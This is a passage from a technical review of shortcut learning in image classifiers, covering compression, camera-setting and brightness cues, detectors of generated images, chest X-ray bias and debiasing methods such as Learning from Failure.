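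The existing benchmarks are worth keeping as tests of performance because users actually meet shifts such as satellite images from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras, but a high score on them doesn't show low reliance. Miller and colleagues present the line as a guide for choosing models under such shifts, and say that it doesn't hold for all of them. Taori and colleagues found that training on more, and more diverse, data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts. But Salaudeen warns, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

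### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, is the clearest natural exception in Miller and colleagues' study. The task is to detect tumours, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

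The hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Training with random colour changes that imitate these differences raised R² from 0.40 to 0.77 and improved average accuracy at the new hospital, so colour probably explains part of the variation. But the experiment doesn't show that the models used colour as evidence for a tumour, because they may only have been sensitive to unfamiliar staining. Miller and colleagues also suspect that the many similar images from each tissue slide contribute to the variation.

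*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can even make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. The mechanism is likely similar to the memorisation of bias-conflicting images. A model can fit a mislabelled image only by giving weight to features unrelated to its true class. This may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in those features then disturbs the model's predictions. Shortcut features can also cause this negative correlation by overshadowing the more complex features of the object. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, more data does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

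A positive relation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a search method called OODSelect to find groups of shifted images where accuracy on the line fails. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A search like OODSelect may find some groups by chance. A shared meaning among the images in a group is evidence against chance, but identifying the cue requires a separate test.

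### Adversarial training can increase reliance

Adversarial training uses images that an attacker has changed by no more than a small, fixed amount. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that this can make a network rely more on spurious features, so robustness to attacks can conflict directly with robustness to natural distribution shift.

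They first prove that, in linear regression, an attacker with budget ε can move the output by at most ε times the size of the weights. If the budget limits the overall length of the change to the inputs (an ℓ₂ attack), size means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If it limits the change to each input separately (an ℓ∞ attack), size means the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

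If an object feature and a cue nearly always have the same value, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the object feature will give nearly the same outputs as one that puts 0.5 on each.

| Weights on object and cue | Largest effect of an ℓ₂ attack | Largest effect of an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 0.5 and 0.17, cue values three times as large | 0.53 ε | 0.67 ε |

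If a model uses the cue as well as the object, an ℓ₂ attacker has to split its perturbation budget between the two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full budget, so the cue helps only if its values are larger than the object's, because the model can then give it a smaller weight. This matches the theoretical finding of Moayeri and colleagues that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when those features have the larger scale.

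Brightness could easily be a cue of this kind. The fourth severity in CIFAR-10-C adds 0.20 to a pixel's value, while a common ℓ∞ limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, so the attacker cannot undo the brightening. Moayeri and colleagues came close to testing this. They slightly raised all the values in one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five. The stronger this link between colour and class was in training, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same link. A model can therefore become harder to attack because it uses a spurious cue. They didn't report accuracy with the link broken, so it is unclear how much accuracy the networks would lose by relying on the cue.

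They did measure reliance on backgrounds. They compared 20 ResNets adversarially trained with ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks, at five budgets each, with ordinary ResNets. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, they replaced each image's background first with one from the same class and then with one from a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy between the two tests than the ordinary network did. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy with same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

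On Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network. The accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten ℓ₂-trained networks but only six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones.

A corruption benchmark would not have revealed this, because ImageNet-C accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy across the 20 networks. On ObjectNet, that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking correlations that ImageNet-C leaves intact, such as the one between object and background. This explanation fits their other results, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

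Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training improves mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. It also helps with some natural shifts. One adversarially trained model in Taori and colleagues' study had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, where many renditions lack the object's natural texture. A training method may therefore reduce reliance on texture while increasing reliance on backgrounds, so we need to specify which cue we mean when we discuss reliance.

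### Measurements that separate skill from reliance

Measuring reliance on a given cue requires at least two accuracies, one on aligned images and one on conflicting images, with the same corruptions at the same severity. For Model B, these are 73.5% and 58.5%. The difference shows that B follows the cue on 15% of images. Dividing 58.5% by 0.85 gives its accuracy on the rest, 68.8%, so B recognises objects better than A when it goes by the object. Unbiased accuracy alone doesn't show how often B follows the cue or how well it recognises objects otherwise.

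Training a control network on the same corruptions, but without linking them to the class, removes the need to assume that each answer follows either the cue or the object. The control's accuracy on the unbiased test set measures general skill under the corruptions, and the drop from its accuracy on clean images measures sensitivity to them. If the first network behaves differently from the control on conflicting images, and several training runs agree, that difference is evidence that it relies on the cue.

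The cue-choice rate belongs in the set too, partly because it uses a larger sample. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images provide only 1,000 aligned images but 9,000 conflicting ones. Suppose a network follows the cue on 2% of images and classifies 60% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is then two points higher on aligned images than on conflicting ones, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce the gap. Its cue-choice rate is 6.4%, compared with 4.4% for a control that ignores the cue, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points.

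All these measurements require test images with known classes and known cues. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted images without labels cannot replace them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets where an attribute is strongly tied to the class, which is where a model is most likely to learn a shortcut. When the researchers instead grouped images by class, without such a tie, the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

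## Do real image collections tie image processing and camera settings to content?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the link between cue and class themselves. Their results matter for ordinary training only if real photo collections contain such links too. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for them in ImageNet and in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Ramos and colleagues had already found traces of compression and camera type in the output of visual encoders, but not why the encoders were sensitive to them. *Invisible Shortcuts*, the 2026 paper, proposes that people photograph and process different subjects differently, so the traces help a network predict the class or caption during training.

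### Measuring the link

Stojnić and colleagues looked at two JPEG settings in ImageNet. The quality setting determines how much detail the compression discards. Chroma subsampling determines whether the file stores colour for each pixel or only for each small block of pixels. Each combination of the two counts as one setting.

They measured how closely these settings go with the class using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categorical variables are unrelated and 1 when the link is perfect:

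V = √(χ² / (n · (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of images, and m is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of class and setting, where "observed" is the number of images with that combination and "expected" is the number expected if class and setting were unrelated.

Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of birds and 100 of kitchens, and each of two settings was used for half the pictures. If subject and setting were unrelated, each combination would have about 50 pictures. If 60 of the birds and 40 of the kitchens have the first setting, all four counts are off by 10, so χ² is 4 · 10²/50 = 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

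The values were 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for the much larger ImageNet-21k. Stojnić and colleagues call both values low and hard to interpret, and use them only to compare the two collections.

Two simple cases give a better idea of their size. In the first, every class has a preferred setting, a share p of its images have it, and the rest get a setting at random. If all settings are equally common overall, V equals p. In the second, a share q of the classes each have a single setting for all their images, while the other classes have no preference. V is then √q.

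| | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Measured V | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Equivalent weak link in every class (calculated) | 4.7% of images | 6.7% of images |
| Equivalent perfect link in a few classes (calculated) | 0.22% of classes | 0.45% of classes |
| V expected from chance alone (calculated) | 0.028 | 0.039 |

A V of 0.047 could therefore mean a faint preference in all 1,000 classes or a perfect link in about two of them. The faint preference would hardly help a network. With 22 equally common settings, it would provide about 0.026 bits of information about the class, a fifth as much as the weakest link in Park and colleagues' texture experiment. But a perfect link in two classes could create a strong shortcut for those two that wouldn't be visible in the average. Calculating V for each class would show which case is closer to the truth.

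The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because V would be slightly above 0 even if JPEG settings had nothing to do with the class. The counts in a finite collection never match the expected ones exactly. With more classes than settings, the typical chance value of V is √((k − 1)/n) for k classes and n images. The table assumes 1.28 million images for ImageNet-1k, and 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes for ImageNet-21k. Stojnić and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. If they didn't, subtracting the chance part of V² leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so both links and the difference between them remain.

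A low V also applies only to these two JPEG settings. Sharpening, resizing, brightness and contrast could each have a stronger or weaker link to the class.

### Are networks trained on ImageNet-21k more sensitive?

Stojnić and colleagues compared pretrained networks of four designs, with one version of each trained on ImageNet-1k and another on ImageNet-21k. They reused two tests from Ramos and colleagues. The first is to predict an image's processing and camera settings from a network's features. The second is nearest-neighbour classification when processing is correlated with class. In the second test, the difference in accuracy between when processing helps and when it hinders measures how much it interferes with recognising the object.

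The ImageNet-21k networks' features contained more information about the settings, and the processing interfered more with their performance. The hypothesis predicts both results because V is higher for ImageNet-21k. However, ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many images and over twenty times as many classes, some of which differ only in small details. Telling these classes apart may require a network to preserve more fine detail, and with it more traces of compression, even if the traces don't help it predict the class. The training recipes also differed slightly. With only two collections, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

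### Compressing each class differently

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95 in steps of 2, with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one of the 22 settings to each class in ImageNet-1k. They then recompressed each training image with its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so V was roughly equal to p. They made seven versions of the training set and trained a ResNet-50 on each.

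About 45 classes share each compression setting, so the setting alone can't identify a class. Even at p = 100%, a network that recognised only the setting would classify at most 2.2% of the images correctly. But the setting narrows 1,000 possible classes to about 45, much as the background in Du's digit experiment narrowed ten digits to five.

On the original test images, a weak link between settings and classes made no noticeable difference to accuracy, but stronger links lowered it more and more. On test images with the same pairing of settings and classes as the training images, accuracy rose with the strength of the link, so the network had evidently learned to use the compression as evidence of the class. The original test images don't follow the assigned pairing, so testing on them is closer to removing the cue than to making it misleading. Accuracy would probably have fallen further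 if every test image had the setting of a different class.

As the JPEG link became stronger, the measure of distraction also rose, and the network's features revealed more about resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture, none of which the experiment had linked to the class. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use low-level traces in general. They found the same pattern in two vision transformers, and in a ResNet-50 when they linked 13 degrees of resizing, instead of compression, to the classes. They didn't test whether the JPEG link also makes a network more sensitive to brightness or contrast.

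In every ResNet-50 tested, a linear classifier could recognise the compression well from the output of the second of five blocks, and even better after the third. In the network trained on the original ImageNet, recognition then became worse in the deeper blocks, so ordinary training discards part of this information. In the network trained with a strong link, recognition kept improving.

In a variant of the experiment, Stojnić and colleagues gave a fixed setting to all images of some classes and random settings to all images of the others. Linking 20% of the classes completely seemed to have a stronger effect than linking 20% of the images in every class, and they suggest that links covering whole classes matter more. But the two designs also differ in V, which by the formulas above is about 0.45 when 20% of the classes are completely linked and 0.20 when 20% of the images in every class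 are linked. This difference in the strength of the link may be enough to explain the result.

### How much do natural links explain?

At p = 0, images in every class are given the 22 settings at random. The features of a network trained on these images contained almost no information about compression, while those of a network trained on the original ImageNet contained more. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that compression and class are linked in the original collection. But the p = 0 network was also trained on every class at many levels of compression, which could have taught it to ignore compression. Randomly altering training images often has this effect, and blurring and colour changes reduced the networks' sensitivity in the same study.

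Another of their experiments makes this alternative more plausible. They took pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had made for the ImageNet classes, compressed them all with the same settings, and trained networks on them.

| Measure | Guessing | Trained on ImageNet photographs | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising JPEG compression | 16.7% | 37.3% | 29.9% |
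| Recognising resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Distraction by JPEG compression | | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Distraction by resizing | | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |

The generated images had no compression differences that could correlate with class, yet the network trained on them was almost as sensitive to compression and more affected by resizing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduced the traces in its training photographs, along with their link to the subject. Another possibility is that networks preserve fine detail because it helps them recognise objects, and respond to compression because it alters that detail. Some sensitivity would then develop without any link to the class. Training on photographs saved without compression and then compressed identically would help distinguish these explanations.

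Image processing had little effect on the network trained on the original photographs, whose ordinary nearest-neighbour accuracy was 78.2%. For compression, accuracy differed by only 2.7 points between the arrangement meant to raise it most and the one meant to lower it most. This fits a weak link between processing and content in the original photographs.

### Camera settings in LAION

About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of LAION, have recorded camera settings. They have captions instead of class labels, so Stojnić and colleagues used a program to sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Some links between settings and topics are easy to understand. Photographers use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and kitchens.

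The researchers treated each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light) as one setting. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images:

- a random sample, with a V of 0.255
- a subset with a stronger link, made by selecting images from the 40 most frequent topics for each setting, with a V of 0.396
- a subset with a weaker link, made by evening out the topics within each setting, with a V of 0.166

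The natural link is several times as strong as the one between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet. But the numbers are not directly comparable, because these settings describe the camera and probably have far more combinations, which also raises the V expected from chance.

They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and measured distraction using the pairs of photographs taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. Training on the subset with the stronger link consistently made the network more easily distracted, and training on the one with the weaker link tended to make it less so. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt gave similar results. But the features of the networks trained with a stronger link didn't clearly reveal more about the camera settings.

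There is some doubt about the mechanism, because the network trained on the subset with the stronger link was also the worst at recognising content, and the one trained on the subset with the weaker link was the best. If a network has learned less about content, the camera will sway its predictions more often, even if its response to the camera is unchanged. Choosing only the most frequent topics for each setting may have made the training images less varied, which could explain why the network learned less.

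Aperture and exposure time control how much light the camera records, and ISO speed controls how strongly it responds, but a camera on automatic adjusts these settings to compensate for the light in the scene. A dark kitchen gets a longer exposure than a bird in the sun, and the two pictures can end up equally bright. The settings also affect noise, motion blur and how out of focus the background is. A link between exposure time and topic is therefore not evidence of a link between brightness and topic, which the experiment didn't measure.

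### Detecting generated images

In datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated pictures, processing can be almost perfectly linked to whether a picture is real or generated. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six such datasets in *Fake or JPEG?*. In all six, the real pictures have mostly been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated ones are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. Each generator also produces pictures of a fixed size, while real photographs usually vary in size.

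GenImage combines real photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. Most of the real photographs have a JPEG quality of 96. Researchers typically train a detector on pictures from one generator and test it on pictures from the others. A ResNet-50 detector tested this way was almost perfect on pictures from the generator it was trained on but did poorly on pictures from many of the others.

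When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, the detectors classified many of them as real, even at quality 95. Compression may have destroyed the traces that generators leave, so this result alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on compression as a sign that an image is real. The researchers therefore took uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces, and compressed them. The table shows how often a detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified these photographs as real.

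| Version of the photographs | Classified as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100.0% |

If compression only made pictures harder to classify, it would not raise accuracy to 100%. Together with the first experiment, this result shows that compression pushes the detector's answer towards "real" for both classes. The detector may have responded to the marks of JPEG compression, or it may have treated fine detail in the faces as traces of a generator until compression removed that detail. Slightly blurring the photographs instead of compressing them would help distinguish these explanations.

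Grommelt and colleagues then removed the difference in compression from the training data. They kept only the real photographs compressed at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same level. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9%, barely better than guessing, to 67.2%. At quality 60, it rose from 50.6% to 55.1%.

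To test the effect of image size, they ran these retrained detectors on real photographs of many sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128 by 128 pixel pictures classified most photographs as real, except very small ones. The detector trained on Midjourney's 1024 by 1024 pictures did worse on large photographs. ResNet-50 receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, so the detectors probably pick up the original size from traces of the resizing.

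Finally, they matched compression and size and balanced the subjects, using only the three generators that produce 512 by 512 pixel pictures. They chose that size because most of the real photographs are close to it. The number of training images fell from about 320,000 to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators only marginally, so most of the gain must come from the other changes. These include a different way of cropping, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of cropping from the effect of size.

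Accuracy fell in one case, by about seven points, for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. Grommelt and colleagues infer that the matching size had helped these detectors, so their earlier scores overestimated how well they recognise an unfamiliar generator.

Later work on detectors accounts for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for test sets with compressed and uncompressed real images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) recompresses the generated images in a sample of GenImage to match the real ones, and also tests on a dataset that stores both kinds without compression. Stojnić and colleagues found in 2026 that sensitivity to such traces can be useful. They tested simple detectors based on features from their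 ResNet-50s. Detectors using features from the network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Those using features from networks trained with a strong JPEG link did noticeably better.

None of these studies isolates brightness or contrast. Compression at quality 95 barely changes either, so the detectors' response to it must come from finer traces. If generated pictures also tend to be brighter or higher in contrast than real ones, matching compression and size would not remove that cue.

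### Chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Differences in body weight don't explain this. A model given only the patients' body-mass index (BMI) had an AUROC of 0.55, while networks given the images scored 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with a similar BMI.

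A diagnostic model might use the same information and miss more illness in some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, define underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they found more of it among Black patients. But Sutariya and Petersen's review of earlier work also reports that such differences tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

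How hospitals record the images may be part of the explanation. Lotter (2024) found that acquisition parameters influence how well AI models recognise race, and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen identify view position, the direction from which the X-rays pass through the chest, as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing differences between sets of X-rays in words, similarly reports that a vision transformer underdiagnosed Asian patients relative to white patients, and attributes this to contextual cues. View position changes the whole image, so its influence is not evidence about brightness or contrast in particular.

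A recording condition can make a model miss illness even if the model hasn't learned to treat that condition as a sign of health. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the model reports illness when the score is above 0. It then misses 15.9% of ill patients. If one group's images come from a machine whose settings lower every score by 0.5, the model misses 30.9% of the ill patients in that group, though its AUROC within the group stays the same. The model might have learned that such images usually show healthy people (reliance), or it might respond poorly to unfamiliar settings (sensitivity). The underdiagnosis rate is the same in both cases. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a comparison of 117 chest X-ray models, likewise finds that the differences between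 groups arise at the decision threshold shared by all patients.

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to isolating brightness and contrast, though it studies recognising race rather than diagnosis. It used 298,827 images from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. For each image, a classifier received only the percentage of pixels at each grey level. Shuffling an X-ray's pixels would leave these percentages unchanged, so they contain no outlines of ribs or lungs, but they do reflect the average brightness, the contrast and the rest of the distribution of grey levels.

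Their headline result is an AUROC of 0.772 for distinguishing Black patients from all others in the combined data, but the paper may have swapped this figure with the classifier's accuracy. It reports an accuracy of 68.5%, although always answering "other" would be right about 75% of the time. A second classifier on the same data has almost exactly the reverse, an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.684. Combining the sources also makes the task easier. About 18% of the images in MIMIC-CXR are of Black patients, compared with about 40% of the remaining images, so knowing only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would give an AUROC of about 0.63. A classifier could therefore do better by recognising the source, like the pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital.

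Results from a single source avoid this problem. At the University of Minnesota, grey levels alone distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.741. Burns and colleagues also looked at images from one model of X-ray machine at another centre, where the AUROC was 0.652. It rose to 0.735 when they used only images taken at the same tube voltage, which affects contrast, and was 0.662 when they limited the exposure to a narrow range. With both restrictions it was 0.618. These differences may be partly noise, since each network was trained only once. When the task was to distinguish Black patients from all others, the AUROC with both restrictions was 0.398, which is worse than guessing.

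Differences in voltage and exposure therefore don't seem to be the main reason why grey levels reveal race. Burns and colleagues warn that body build still affects the grey levels, because soft tissue, bone and background differ in brightness. Networks that saw the full images from the same machine reached 0.99, so grey levels hold only part of the information about race in the images.

Sutariya and Petersen changed the contrast of chest X-rays directly, using a standard method that divides each image into tiles and spreads out the grey levels within each tile, up to a limit. They trained a network to diagnose disease from processed MIMIC-CXR images, then froze it and trained a classifier to recognise race from its features. The AUROC for race was 0.642, compared with 0.639 without the processing. On CheXpert, a collection from elsewhere, the values were 0.624 and 0.623. Cropping the images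 to the lungs lowered the CheXpert value to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis.

Evening out local contrast thus didn't make race harder to recognise. This is evidence against local contrast as the main source of information about race, but the method equalises contrast only partly, and a network trained on the altered images could have learned other cues. The experiment also doesn't show that the network used race or contrast in its diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen also compared diagnostic AUROC between racial groups. On CheXpert, the average gap was 0.078 without processing and 0.071 with it. AUROC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so a smaller gap doesn't show whether the model missed fewer ill patients in any group.

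## Which training changes reduce the reliance?

One way to prevent a shortcut is to vary the cue at random during training so that it stops predicting the label, but this requires knowing or guessing what the cue is. Another way is to give more weight to bias-conflicting images. This works for unknown cues, but only if the training set contains such images.

### How wide does colour jitter have to be?

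Colour jitter changes the brightness, contrast and colours of a training image by a random amount each time the network trains on it. Suppose every truck in the training set has an average brightness of 0.50 and every cat 0.70, a gap equal to the 0.20 that CIFAR-10-C adds when it brightens images at severity 4. Suppose also that the jitter adds a number drawn uniformly from between −a and +a to the brightness of each image.

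| Jitter | Trucks | Cats | Best accuracy from brightness alone | Does brightness still identify an unaltered image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 100% | Yes |
| ±0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 100% | Yes |
| ±0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 83% | Yes |
| ±0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 70% | No |

Brightness jitter of ±0.05 does not reduce the reliance, because the darkest cat is still brighter than the brightest truck. With jitter of ±a, the two ranges start to overlap when a exceeds half the gap between the classes' original brightness levels, and the best accuracy from brightness alone is then ½ + gap/(4a). But at ±0.15 the shortcut still works on unaltered images, because an unaltered truck has a brightness of 0.50 and no cat in training was that dark. Both original levels fall inside the overlap only when a exceeds the whole gap, and within the overlap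 brightness does not distinguish the classes.

Even with brightness jitter of ±0.25, the darkest training images are all trucks and the brightest are all cats, so a network may still weakly associate brightness with class. Wider jitter would reduce this further, but strong brightening destroys detail because pixel values are clipped at 1. If brightening has pushed a cat's pale fur to that limit, darkening the image later turns the patch grey without restoring its detail, and the network could learn flat patches as a cue. Brightness jitter also doesn't remove any difference in contrast between the classes.

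Jitter's big advantage is that it can work even if every training image is bias-aligned. But it has to continue through any later fine-tuning, because Park and colleagues' networks began relying on a texture shortcut within one epoch once the link between texture and label was restored.

### AugMix, and why resemblance matters

Most work on corruption robustness also relies on altering the training images, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls a dominant direction. *AugMix* (2019) introduced one of the best-known methods, which applies randomly chosen simple operations in several separate chains and then blends the resulting images in a weighted average. Variety helps because a network tends to memorise a fixed alteration, but a single long chain of operations soon degrades the image. Blending several chains gives variety with less damage.

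The recipe also penalizes the network when its predictions for differently altered versions of an image disagree. The penalty, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions are from their average. With two classes, predictions of 90% and 50% for "truck" give a penalty of about 0.10, and identical predictions give none.

On the RobustBench leaderboard, a WideResNet-40-2 trained with AugMix has a mean CIFAR-10-C error of 11.2%, compared with 26.5% for a standard WideResNet-28-10. The standard network is larger, so size is unlikely to explain the AugMix model's lower error.

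AugMix may not remove a brightness shortcut. Researchers who follow the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions must leave brightness and contrast changes out of AugMix's operations. If every brightened training image shows a cat and stays bright in all its altered versions, a network that predicts "cat" because of the brightness makes the same prediction for every version, so AugMix's consistency penalty is zero.

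*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) represents image changes as points in a feature space and measures how close a training augmentation is to a test corruption. Closeness correlated strongly with performance. Recently proposed augmentations did significantly worse on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, so some of the progress on that benchmark may come from augmentations that happen to resemble its 15 corruptions. Someone who wants to remove a known brightness shortcut needs that resemblance, so the augmentation should change brightness.

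### Colour jitter, blur and greyscale on ImageNet

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether augmentation makes a network less sensitive to the traces that cameras and processing, such as compression and resizing, leave in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They already trained their ResNet-50 with RandAugment, a standard set of random alterations, and removing any one alteration often made the network more sensitive to these traces. Adding Gaussian blur reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings. Adding colour jitter, blur and random conversion to greyscale together reduced both sensitivities by a large factor.

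They also developed a repair for networks that have finished training. It leaves the network alone and adds one linear layer that transforms its features. The training data are ImageNet images recompressed with different JPEG settings, and the procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to recognise the JPEG setting from the transformed features.
2. Freeze that classifier and train the added layer to defeat it. The loss rewards the layer for making the classifier's answers as uncertain as possible, for pushing apart images with the same setting, and for staying close to the original features.

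Each step lasts ten epochs, and the pair of steps runs ten times. The table compares the two remedies. "Distraction" is again the difference in accuracy between helpful and misleading traces.

| Measure | Neither | Augmentations | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising JPEG compression | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Recognising resizing | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Recognising the camera's manufacturer | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
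| Distraction by JPEG compression | 2.7 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The two remedies work about equally well. Together they nearly eliminate distraction by compression, but they lower ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. All the features still predict compression better than guessing (16.7%), so the network can detect the cue without being much affected by it. The experiment doesn't include brightness or contrast as cues.

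### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues developed their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), for cases in which nobody has identified the cue. It exploits the order of learning, in which a network fits the aligned images first. Two networks train side by side. The first is deliberately biased, and its failures show the second which images to concentrate on. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

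1. Update the biased network with a loss that favours images it already classifies well.
2. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss of both networks on every image.
3. Give each image a weight that is large if the biased network does badly on it compared with the other network.
4. Update the second network with its cross-entropy loss multiplied by these weights.

The loss in step 1 is generalised cross-entropy:

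GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and Nam and colleagues use q = 0.7. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q. For an aligned image with p = 0.99 the factor is 0.99, so almost nothing changes. For a conflicting image with p = 0.01 it is 0.04. The biased network therefore learns very little from the conflicting images and is less likely to memorise them.

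The weight in step 3 is

W = CE(biased) / (CE(biased) + CE(second))

Suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an aligned image, and the second network gives it 0.60. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, so W is about 0.02. On a conflicting image the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.30, with losses of 3.91 and 1.20, and W is 0.76. At 99.5% alignment there are 199 aligned images for each conflicting one. With these weights the conflicting images would make up 17% of the total weight instead of 0.5%. (In practice the method smooths the losses over time before it computes W.)

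The table gives unbiased accuracy on the first set of corruptions, which includes brightness and contrast. Group DRO sorts the training images into 100 groups, one for each combination of class and corruption, and minimises the loss on the worst group. REPAIR reweights images to make the corruption less informative. Both require a label for the corruption in every training image. HEX needs no such labels, but it is designed to remove the cue on the assumption that the cue is a texture.

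| Alignment ratio | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO | REPAIR | HEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% | 48.7% | 21.7% |
| 98% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 17.8% |
| 99% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 16.6% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 15.4% |

LfF gains 13.8 points at 99.5% alignment, and conflict accuracy rises from 10.5% to 28.6%. It beats Group DRO at every ratio here without using the corruption labels, but on the second set the two tie at about 34% at 99.5% alignment. Group DRO may do worse because the network memorises the small groups. At 99.5% alignment, most groups contain about three images, and a network that has memorised them has a low training loss in every group.

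Some of the errors that remain after a training change occur because the network can't recognize the object well enough. Comparing its accuracy on aligned and conflicting images still shows how often it uses the corruption to choose a class.

| Alignment ratio | Method | Aligned accuracy (calculated) | Conflict accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
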